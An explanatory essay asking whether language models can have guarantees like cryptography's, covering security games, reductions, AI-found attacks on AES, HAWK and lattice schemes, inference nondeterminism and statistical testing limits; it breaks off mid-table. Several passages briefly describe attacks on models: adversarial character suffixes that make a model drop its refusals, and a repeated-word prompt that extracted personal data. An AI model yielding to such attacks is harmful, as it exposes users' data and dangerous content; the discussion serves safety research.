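# Can large language models have guarantees as strong as those of cryptography?

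## What does a cryptographic guarantee promise, and what is being asked of language models?

Cryptography is the study of how to protect information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. For most of its history, inventors judged a cipher by how intricate it looked, and sooner or later somebody broke it. Since about 1980, cryptographers have instead stated exactly what a scheme should achieve and what an attacker can do, and then proved that no such attacker will succeed unless some well-studied mathematical problem is easier to solve than anyone has found it to be.

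Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They produce text piece by piece, using billions of numbers fitted to a vast body of writing during training. Developers test these models at length, but they cannot offer a bank or a hospital the kind of guarantee that comes with a good cipher. Many people think they never will, because the models are "statistical" or because nobody understands the numbers. Whether those people are right depends on what a cryptographic guarantee promises.

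### The encryption game

A cipher must do more than keep its key hidden or stop listeners from recovering a whole message. Suppose an employer sends a contract over a line on which others may be listening. A scheme that ignored its key and sent the contract unencrypted would still keep the key hidden. A cipher that kept listeners from recovering the whole text could still reveal nine tenths of it, including the salary. Even a cipher that hides every digit of the salary might reveal whether it is above $100,000.

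Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali found a definition in 1982 that closes all these gaps, and cryptographers now usually present it as a game. A referee draws a random key. The adversary, anyone trying to make the property fail, picks two messages of equal length and gives them to the referee. The referee tosses a coin to choose which one to encrypt and returns the result, and the adversary guesses which message it was. Because the adversary picks the messages, any leak is enough to win. For example, an adversary who can tell large salaries from small ones in encrypted contracts submits one contract of each kind. The messages must have equal length because most ciphers do not hide length.

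Pure guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the distance from one half, which cryptographers call the adversary's advantage:

advantage = | Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |

An adversary who is nearly always wrong has as large an advantage as one who is nearly always right, since reversing every answer turns one into the other.

The one-time pad limits every adversary to an advantage of exactly zero, whatever their computing power. It combines each bit of the message with a fresh random bit of key, so the encrypted message is equally consistent with every possible message of that length. The key must be as long as the message, so a gigabyte of video needs a gigabyte of key. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy is impossible with a shorter key. Everyday ciphers use short keys instead, so an adversary can learn something about the message by trying possible keys.

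A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An adversary who tests a billion keys a second for about 37 years tries 2⁶⁰ of them, so the probability of finding the right key is 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸, or about one in 300 billion billion. If the search fails, the adversary can still guess between the two messages and be right half the time. As long as the messages are long enough that a wrong key almost never produces either of them, the overall success rate is 2⁻⁶⁸ + (1 − 2⁻⁶⁸)/2 = 1/2 + 2⁻⁶⁹, which gives the adversary an advantage of 2⁻⁶⁹.

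Cryptographers call such a chance negligible. MIT's *lecture 2*, from a course on cryptography, defines a function μ of the key length λ as negligible if, for every polynomial p, μ(λ) is below 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough. So 2⁻λ is negligible, while 1/λ¹⁰ is not. An adversary who repeats an attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success. The definition must allow a chance above zero because, with a short key, even one random guess at the key can raise the success rate slightly above one half. But it only describes a trend as keys grow, so a user with one particular key needs an actual number like the one above.

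Counting keys only accounts for an adversary who tries them all, and a cleverer one may not search for the key at all. The substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has about 2⁸⁸ keys, but a person can break it by hand using a table of letter frequencies. A guarantee has to hold against every strategy the adversary has enough computing power to carry out, including those nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers establish this with a reduction, a proof that breaking the system would also solve a problem they assume to be hard.

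For example, suppose an online casino draws a roulette number from 0 to 36 and publishes it in encrypted form before a gambler bets on odd or even, high or low. An honest bet wins 18 times in 37, or 48.65%. Suppose also that a gambler who studies the encrypted number wins 50% of the time, by a method nobody can explain. Anyone could use this gambler to play the encryption game. The player would draw a roulette number r at random, submit r and 0 as the two messages, and pass the encrypted result to the gambler. If the gambler's bet would win on r, the player guesses that the referee encrypted r; otherwise the player guesses 0. When the referee has encrypted 0, the gambler has learned nothing about r, so the bet wins on r 18 times in 37. When the referee has encrypted r, the bet wins half the time. The player therefore guesses correctly in 50.68% of games, which is too large an advantage over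 chance for a secure cipher to allow, so no such gambler can exist if the cipher is secure.

The cipher's security can rest on something simpler in the same way. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), the opening lecture of a course at MIT, explains how. If some function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, then programs can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no feasible test can tell from a random one. Cryptographers use such sequences to build functions that look random, and use those functions to build secure encryption. All of this depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a feasible time. One candidate problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*,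 Goldwasser (2026) judged that a new attack on some lattices, found by AI, would need astronomical resources to threaten systems now in use.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A cryptographic guarantee has a precise property, a defined adversary, a bound on the chance of failure, and stated grounds for believing the bound. For the cipher, the property is that nobody can tell which of two messages the referee encrypted. The adversary is any program that sees the encrypted text and runs for a feasible time. The bound is a negligible advantage, and the grounds are a reduction and a named hardness assumption. Cryptographers make many assumptions about what the adversary can do, but none about which strategy it will use.

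A small change to one part of the security definition can make a safe scheme insecure. If the adversary can ask for encryptions of chosen messages before the game begins, any cipher that always encrypts the same message the same way fails completely, because the adversary can ask for the encryption of one of the two messages in advance and compare it with the encrypted text it is given in the game. Ciphers that withstand this stronger adversary typically add fresh randomness each time they encrypt.

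### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Given some text, the network combines the tokens with the weights in a long series of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might assign 97% to "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

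A short routine outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. The routine adds the token to the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and the cycle goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

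Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program feeds the network a stretch of real text, compares the network's distribution with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made that token more likely. After very many such steps the network predicts text well. Further rounds of training favour the answers that human raters or automatic checkers prefer, and developers use these rounds to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. When someone asks for instructions for a bomb, the trained weights make tokens that begin a refusal very probable. The refusal exists only as this effect of the weights, since no programmer writes a rule that forbids such instructions.

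### Two meanings of "statistical"

People who call language models statistical may mean that a model's behaviour is learned from data or that its answers are chosen by chance. Either can be true without the other. A developer can remove the chance by always taking the most probable token, and the model's behaviour will still be learned from data. A cipher learns nothing from data, but its security depends on a random key and often on further random choices during encryption. A cryptographic security bound is itself a statement about probabilities, so chance alone does not separate the two fields.

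Opacity is separate from both learning and chance. A model is opaque when we lack an explanation, in terms a person can follow, of why its weights produce its behaviour. A straight line fitted to house prices and floor areas is learned from data but transparent, because two numbers describe it completely. A programmer can also write code that involves no learning or chance but that no reader can follow. Discussions of AI safety often conflate these properties. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and colleagues, 2021) contrasts ordinary software with machine learning systems, which run on "inscrutable weights learned by gradient optimizers", a phrase that covers both opacity and learning.

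The distinction matters because these features affect different parts of a guarantee. Chance affects the bound, which can allow for it. Learning removes the designer's reason to expect the property to hold on inputs unlike the training text, because nobody deliberately built the property into an identifiable part of the model. Opacity threatens the grounds for the guarantee, since a proof about the weights has to start from something we understand about them. Size is a further difficulty, because a check that works on a hundred weights may be infeasible on a hundred billion.

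### Empirical, statistical and formal assurance

At present, developers mostly test a model by trying to make it fail. Szyller (2026) called this empirical assurance in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, a lecture on guarantees in machine learning, and gave an example of it failing. OpenAI said that it removes personal information from its training data, but in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it produced names, email addresses and phone numbers. Refusals can be just as unreliable. A model that refuses a request for bomb instructions may comply when a string of meaningless characters is added to the end, and free software now finds such strings automatically.

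Such attacks are useful because, as Szyller granted, they expose bugs and mistaken assumptions. But a failed attack puts no bound on what other attackers could do. It shows that one group failed with the methods it had at the time, which supports a general conclusion only if no more capable attacker ever tries.

Statistical assurance comes from testing a random sample, which gives a numerical bound on the failure rate. If a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from some source and the model handles all of them properly, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts from that source is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing in this way that the failure rate is below 2⁻⁶⁸ would take nearly 10²¹ prompts. A bigger problem is that the conclusion covers only prompts drawn in the same way, and an adversary does not draw prompts at random. Even without an adversary, knowing the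 average may not be enough. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan imagine a patient whose medical file goes to a model with 99% accuracy on the usual tests. The patient wants to know whether this particular diagnosis is correct, which can't be determined from the model's average accuracy.

Formal assurance is a proof that a stated property holds. Szyller puts cryptography at this end of the scale, along with a system that is perfectly safe because it never does anything. In the middle he puts assurances that hold "with probability". That label can mislead, because a limit on a probability may be either an estimate from a sample or a theorem. Cryptography's bounds are theorems, given their assumptions. So are those of differential privacy, which adds noise to a computation to limit how much anyone can learn from the output about whether a particular person's record was in the data. A guarantee for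 a language model could likewise allow a small chance of failure and still be formal, if someone proved the limit on that chance.

### The claim that language models cannot have such guarantees

The modest version of the claim is about current methods. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, observed that modern machine learning methods come without safety guarantees, unlike the mathematical tools engineers commonly use. This observation leaves open whether such guarantees could exist.

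On the strong version of this view, the gap follows from what language models are. Cryptographers look for simple designs that they can prove secure, and discard designs that they can't. Complexity can weaken a cipher. When German engineers added a reflecting wheel to the Enigma cipher machine, they made it more complicated but easier to break, because the extra wheel meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself. An optimiser finds a language model's weights without regard to whether anything can be proved about them, and keeps whatever predicts text well or earns good ratings, however tangled. The result is billions of numbers with no evident structure that a proof could use. Nobody has defined the model's purpose, roughly "help people and do no harm", mathematically either. On this view, developers have no starting point for a reduction and can only go on testing.

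The best-developed argument on this side comes from Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of essays that Hendrycks co-wrote. It classes deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as an engineering science, in which people tinker until something works and theory follows later, if at all. In the 1980s, researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics, using much geometry and optimisation, but networks trained on large collections of images eventually overtook that work. Certain design tricks help a network to learn, but researchers cannot agree why, even in hindsight. Pragmatic AI Safety concludes that mathematical guarantees of safety would be ideal but will be very hard to obtain in such a field. When a reader raised cryptography as a counterexample, one of the co-authors agreed that it lends itself to proof but said that theory has less to offer in deep learning. The co-author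 added that even RSA, a widely used encryption method, rests on little more than many people's failure to find an efficient way to factor large numbers.

The essays claim only that attacks can be made "very hard", which is weaker than "impossible". They recommend making attacks harder step by step, as security engineers do in practice. According to them, going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe is well worth doing.

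The historical argument also proves less than it may seem to. It concerns whether theory can predict which designs will perform well. The record of computer vision is little evidence about whether we can prove that one finished network, with its weights fixed, has a particular property. Another reader objected that theory had in fact shaped machine learning for decades and then lost out because learning from data gave more capable systems. If so, a provable system may have to be less capable, which would be a serious drawback but would not mean that no proof can exist.

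The roulette example gives a better reason for doubt. The reduction there works without any understanding of the gambler, so cryptographers are used to reasoning about things they cannot see into. But the opaque party in their proofs is the attacker. They built the cipher and know it completely, whereas a language model is opaque and is also the thing that needs the guarantee.

### The cryptographers' proposal

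Some cryptographers nevertheless think their method will carry over. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford, Goldwasser likened it to a cookbook recipe: define the task, model the adversary mathematically, define what a secure solution would be, build one, and prove it secure under a stated assumption. She proposes following the same steps for machine learning, replacing "secure" with "trustworthy". Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan have organised their MIT course around that plan, with modules on verification, robustness and alignment, privacy, and watermarks that identify machine-written text.

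The recipe can also end in a proof that no solution exists. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan treat that as a normal result and list the usual responses, which are to ask for a weaker property, assume a weaker adversary, or look for a new kind of assumption. Their programme therefore does not require every desirable property of a language model to be provable.

In her Oxford talk, Goldwasser said that machine learning researchers tend to object that the adversary does not belong in their subject. They argue that a model that recognises tumours is useful even without an adversary, whereas encryption is pointless if nobody is listening. She answered that AI systems are now very attractive targets, and that users should feel safer with a system that works in the presence of an adversary than with one that works only if the adversary behaves in a particular way. For example, a defence against one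 type of altered image does little good if somebody can stick a patch on a stop sign instead. She would assume limits on the adversary's resources, such as computing time and data, but not on its strategy.

The proposal is a research programme, and its proponents say that the two fields differ. Cryptography usually computes in finite number systems, where arithmetic is exact, while neural networks compute with approximations to real numbers. Cryptographers generally go from theory to practice, while the MIT slides describe AI as "empirically driven" and "optimistic". Goldwasser's sharpest complaint in Oxford was that machine learning papers, though full of remarkable ideas, very rarely define what they are doing, which is the first step of the recipe. She said that anyone who wants to prove something about alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what people intend, must first supply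 a definition that other researchers may not accept.

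## How firm are cryptography's own guarantees?

The cryptographers' recipe ends in a proof that depends on an assumption that may be false, and nobody knows how to avoid making such an assumption. An adversary who has seen a few messages and their encryptions can test any key by trying it on them. An assumption-free proof that no fast program can find a short key would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

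In 2026 AI models found faster attacks on several cryptographic schemes, including some that protect the internet. A sceptic could conclude that cryptography is no better off than language models, because cryptographers, like the developers of those models, only believe their systems are safe.

### Trust without a reduction

Some schemes come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem. For ML-KEM, which many browsers and web servers now use to agree on secret keys, that problem is Module-LWE, roughly the task of recovering secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Once two computers share a key, they usually encrypt their data with AES, which has no such proof.

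NIST, the US standards agency, adopted AES in 2001 after a public competition. AES-128, the version with 128-bit keys, arranges 16 bytes of the message in a four-by-four square and scrambles them in ten rounds. A typical round replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the bytes within each column and combines the result with bytes derived from the key. The whole description is a few pages long, so anyone can study it.

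The designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, proved that certain kinds of attack would fail. One of these is differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for a predictable difference in the results. If two squares differ anywhere in a column, at least five of the eight bytes that enter and leave that column's mixing step differ. Daemen and Rijmen proved from this that a difference must pass through the table at least 25 times in any four rounds. The table turns one given difference into another with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶, so a complete path through four rounds has a probability of at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The 2¹²⁸ possible blocks form only 2¹²⁷ pairs with a given difference. Even an attacker who encrypted all of them would have a chance of at most about one in eight million of seeing any pair follow that path.

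Daemen and Rijmen proved a similar limit for linear cryptanalysis, which looks for combinations of message bits and encrypted bits that agree slightly more often than chance. These proofs assume that the key material in each round is independent and random, and they cover one path at a time, although many paths can lead to the same difference. They also don't rule out other methods of attack. The designers knew of one that broke six rounds, so they added four more as a margin. Other researchers soon reached seven rounds but have got no further in the quarter of a century since. The best published attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

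### The attacks of 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described, among other results, a faster attack on seven rounds of AES-128 that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found with little human help. Earlier attacks of this type compute a huge table in advance and, at one stage, try 256 values of an unknown quantity, with a table lookup for each. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which at a billion a second would take about 90,000 times the age of the universe. The attack does not affect the full ten-round cipher.

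The margin on some lesser-known ciphers shrank much more. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour, though it does not break the full cipher either.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, fared worse. Digital signatures prove who wrote a message, and NIST was considering HAWK as a standard that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK starts with a very regular lattice and disguises it, and a forger has to undo the disguise. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. This reduced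 the number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

HAWK-256 was made only for attackers to practise on. The sizes proposed for actual use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 (The Hacker News, 2026), and both remain impractical to attack. But the attack halves the effective key length at every size, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it from the competition. One of them, Leo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. The attack does not work on other lattice schemes.

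The lattice results that Anthropic published on November 30 concern ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA, which are already in use. Both standards run faster because their lattices have extra algebraic structure, and Anthropic's AI found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The lattices consist of k components of size n, and for a fixed k the algorithm's running time grows as n^(O(log n)), much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. If the formula were exactly n^(log₂ n), the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256 and 2⁸¹ at n = 512. With exponential growth, doubling n would have squared the number of steps, to 2¹²⁸.

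The real formula has unfavourable constants in the exponent, and the exponent also grows with k. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, some of whose members Anthropic had briefed, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest versions of both standards this way would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The standards also reach their higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256, but the new algorithm has its advantage when n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of the standards to do nothing for now.

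The reduction from ML-KEM to Module-LWE is still valid, but there is now less reason to accept the assumption that Module-LWE is hard for a quantum computer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the problem no longer counts as hard. He later added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can slow the growth in computation as k increases. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack either with ordinary computers or on lattices without the extra structure. Some of its other results strengthen the case for those lattices.

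An assumption can also turn out to be false without any practical effect. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly certain logic problems become harder as they grow. Every proof that relied on the hypothesis has lost its basis. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large, so nobody can solve actual problems any faster.

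The most serious news came in December, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some systems that protect the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) had restated its confidence in those standards on December 3.

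The companies have not published their methods or said which systems are affected. Johnson (2026) reported in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that in March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting one widely used type of elliptic-curve key from certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites. Google did not explain why. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much security these systems have lost and have to rely on what the companies and the government say.

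### Attacks that the proof does not cover

A system can also fail while its assumption holds. AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time, so longer messages need a way to link the blocks. In a method called CBC, the sender combines each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. Cryptographers have proved that CBC is secure in the encryption game if AES scrambles blocks in a way that nobody can tell from random.

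Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender pads it. In one common format, one missing byte is filled with the value 1, two missing bytes are each filled with the value 2, and so on. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that if a server reports incorrect padding, an attacker can decrypt the whole message without ever learning the key. The attacker sends the server an intercepted block with a made-up block in front of it. Because of how CBC links blocks, changing the last byte of the made-up block changes the last byte the server decrypts in a known way. The attacker tries up to 256 values until the server stops reporting an error, which usually means the decrypted byte is 1. From the value that worked, the attacker can calculate the last byte of the original message, then repeat the process for the byte before it. Decrypting a whole block takes about 4,096 requests at most.

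The theorem about CBC remains true, but it assumes an adversary who never sees how a server reacts to altered messages. When programmers made all the error messages identical, researchers found that the server's response time could reveal the same information. Cryptographers responded by strengthening the definition to let the adversary submit altered encrypted messages. Schemes that meet the new definition reject any such message before looking at its padding.

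The proof also doesn't cover ordinary programming errors. Anthropic's model found several in major cryptographic libraries, the shared code programmers use for encryption.

### The case against "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes argued more broadly in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, that the word "proof" gives people too much confidence. Definitions can leave out real attacks, as with CBC, and published proofs can be wrong. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, along with a security proof. The method was adopted in standards and products, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof.

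Koblitz and Menezes also objected that a correct proof can guarantee very little. Suppose a reduction has to run an attack 2⁶⁰ times to solve a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, and ten thousand processors, each doing a billion steps a second, could do 2⁶⁸ steps in about a year. A user who sees only "provably secure" may think an attack would need 2¹²⁸ steps.

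Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, replied sharply in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He argued that their article rested on philosophical mistakes and a misunderstanding of a quarter of a century of theoretical research. Their examples do show that people should read security theorems closely, because some guarantee less than their users think. But they are a poor argument for doing without proofs. Shoup could find the gap because he had a written proof to check, and other researchers soon proved that the method is secure with RSA after all. Anyone can also see the 2⁶⁰ in a loose reduction, and a cautious designer can choose longer keys to compensate.

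### What is left after an attack

The sceptic is right that cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. Johnson reports that the head of NIST's post-quantum work said every round of its evaluation had removed at least one algorithm because of newly found flaws. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke one late candidate, SIKE. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that confidence should come from withstanding scrutiny and adapting to discoveries rather than from an absence of attacks. Developers of language models also invite attacks and fix what they find, so they could say something similar. The comparison therefore depends on what each side knows after an attack succeeds.

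Van Gent and Pulles had identified the discovery that would undermine HAWK before anyone made it. Once it was made, researchers could tell which property of HAWK's lattice had caused the failure, and therefore which other schemes were safe from that attack. The developer of a language model starts with no assumption comparable to HAWK's. If a string of meaningless characters gets the model to explain how to build a bomb, the developer learns that training didn't make the model refuse as expected, but this gives little indication of which other requests will get through.

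The loss of security is also easier to measure in cryptography. HAWK-256 lost 26 bits of security, and the known attacks on AES-128 that are much faster than trying every key break at most seven of its ten rounds, even in theory. The developer of a language model can count how often an attack works and how many attempts it takes. Those numbers are useful, but they describe only that attack. Without an earlier estimate of how much work the most efficient possible attack would take, nobody can calculate how much protection has been lost or how much remains. Language models also have no equivalent of the seven-round version of AES. Breaking a smaller model does not show how close a larger one is to failing, because the smaller model is not the larger one with some of its protection removed.

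Cryptographers usually have a replacement for a broken scheme, too. If the structured lattices fail, they can turn to unstructured ones, and CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Replacement can be slow and incomplete. NSA (2026) warned that some devices have signature checks built into hardware that may have to be replaced, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A developer can often replace a language model faster than a bank can replace its encryption. But the new model is trained in much the same way as the old one, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could say that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics without the weaknesses they had found.

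So cryptography is better off, though the December discoveries are nearly an exception while their details are secret. AES is the most useful comparison for language models, because people trust it without a reduction. They trust it because everyone agrees on what would count as breaking it, the design is public and has stayed the same for 25 years, and attacks on weakened versions show how much margin is left. Language model developers, by contrast, often replace their leading models and usually keep the weights secret. Attackers also still get past the models' refusals, so language models have no long record of failed attacks like the one AES has.

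## Does a model's randomness prevent exact statements about it?

A language model may give two different answers to the same question, but randomness alone doesn't rule out guarantees about its answers. Encryption is often random too, and cryptographers can still prove things about it. To prove something about a random process, we need to know its probabilities or at least put limits on them.

Anyone who has a language model's weights can compute the probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without asking the question thousands of times. If the model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" 97% and then the end marker 50%, the one-word answer "Paris" has a probability of 48.5%.

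Developers can also reduce the chance. The formula that turns the score zᵢ of each token into a probability contains a setting T, called the temperature:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities that training gave it. Lower temperatures favour the tokens with the highest scores, and at "temperature zero" the program always takes the top token. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, so unless the program discards unlikely tokens, any answer is possible and developers cannot promise that a bad one will never appear. Cryptographic definitions allow a negligible chance of failure for much the same reason.

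### Why the same question can get different answers at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

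The variation begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He's team showed that the usual routines on a graphics chip give identical results whenever they run on identical data, contrary to a common theory that the variation arises because the chip's many parts finish in an unpredictable order.

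The server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The routines add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, which can change the rounding slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can swap their ranking, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same. The rewritten routines were slower: in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster system that keeps the original routines but controls the sizes of the batches they receive. It handles 15 to 324% more text in the same time than the rewritten routines do.

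Reusing saved work from an earlier request can also change an answer, even when the server handles the request alone, as *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines determinism for the whole system. A system with a fixed model and setup is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator produce the same scores, down to the last bit, and the same tokens at every position that both requests reach. The definition also covers sampled answers, because computers draw their "random" tokens with a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same state.

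Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have modes that aim for this. Qin and colleagues found that some settings of these modes passed every test on a Llama model, but all four settings they tried on a small Gemma model produced mismatches. They built their own serving program and proved that it meets the definition. The proof shows that a request's scores depend only on its own text, however the server schedules or stores the work, and that the arithmetic routines perform the same operations in the same order. In 5,488 comparisons across seven models, the scores matched every time.

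The proof still assumes that the compiler and the graphics chip work correctly, and the program runs more slowly than competing programs do in their ordinary modes. The proof also guarantees only repeatability, and as the program's designers point out, one that always returned zeros would meet their definition. But the unwanted variation comes from the software that runs the model, and engineers can remove it.

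### What clean tests can prove

A developer who sees only a model's answers has to estimate its failure rate by counting. Suppose the developer asks a question n times and gets no bad answers. If each answer independently has a probability p of being bad, the chance of n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, such a run would be very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

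(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees a million good answers in a row can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that gave a billion answers a day could produce 3,000 bad ones daily. To get the limit down to 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of guessing an AES-128 key at the first attempt, the developer would need about 10³⁹ good answers in a row. Collecting them at a billion answers a second would take around two trillion times the age of the universe.

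If some answers are bad, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives both a lower and an upper limit. For x failures in n trials, the 95% limits p_L and p_U are the solutions of

Pr[x or more failures, if the rate is p_L] = 0.025

Pr[x or fewer failures, if the rate is p_U] = 0.025

Four failures in 1,000 trials, for example, give an interval from about 0.11% to 1.02%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than the rule of three's 3/n because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule allows 5% on one side.

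Engineers met the same difficulty long before language models. A common requirement for flight-control software is a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program this reliable would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours. On average, testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

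Fixing bugs during the tests does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the records of six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued down to the required rate, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained that progress in making software reliable slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also warned that test results predict reliability only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely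 high reliability in complex software.

These two papers are about hand-written programs that make no random choices. Testing was inadequate because the required failure rates were so low, and it would be just as inadequate for language models if they were neither random nor learned from data. Cryptographers calculate the chance of guessing an AES key from the number of keys, not by counting failed guesses. Someone with a model's weights can likewise calculate the probability of an answer instead of waiting for it to appear.

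### Adding up the probabilities

The chance that a model answers a given prompt badly is the sum of the probabilities of all its bad answers. There are far too many possible answers to list, but *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) showed that examining the most probable ones is often sufficient. The method needs a checker, a program that accepts or rejects any finished answer.

BEAVER arranges the possible answers as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and every partial answer has a known probability. At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable partial or finished answer it has not yet processed. If the answer is partial, BEAVER runs the model once to divide that answer's probability among the possible next tokens. If the answer is finished, the checker accepts or rejects it.

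Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I get my money back after 30 days?" The shop gives only store credit by then, so the checker rejects any answer that promises a refund. With invented numbers, BEAVER might proceed as follows:

| Item | What happens | Chance of an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | The model gives "No" 0.91, "Yes" 0.05 and all other openings 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
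| "No…" | The answer ends here with 0.60, continues with "sorry" with 0.30 and otherwise with 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| "No." | The checker accepts it | 0.60 to 1 |
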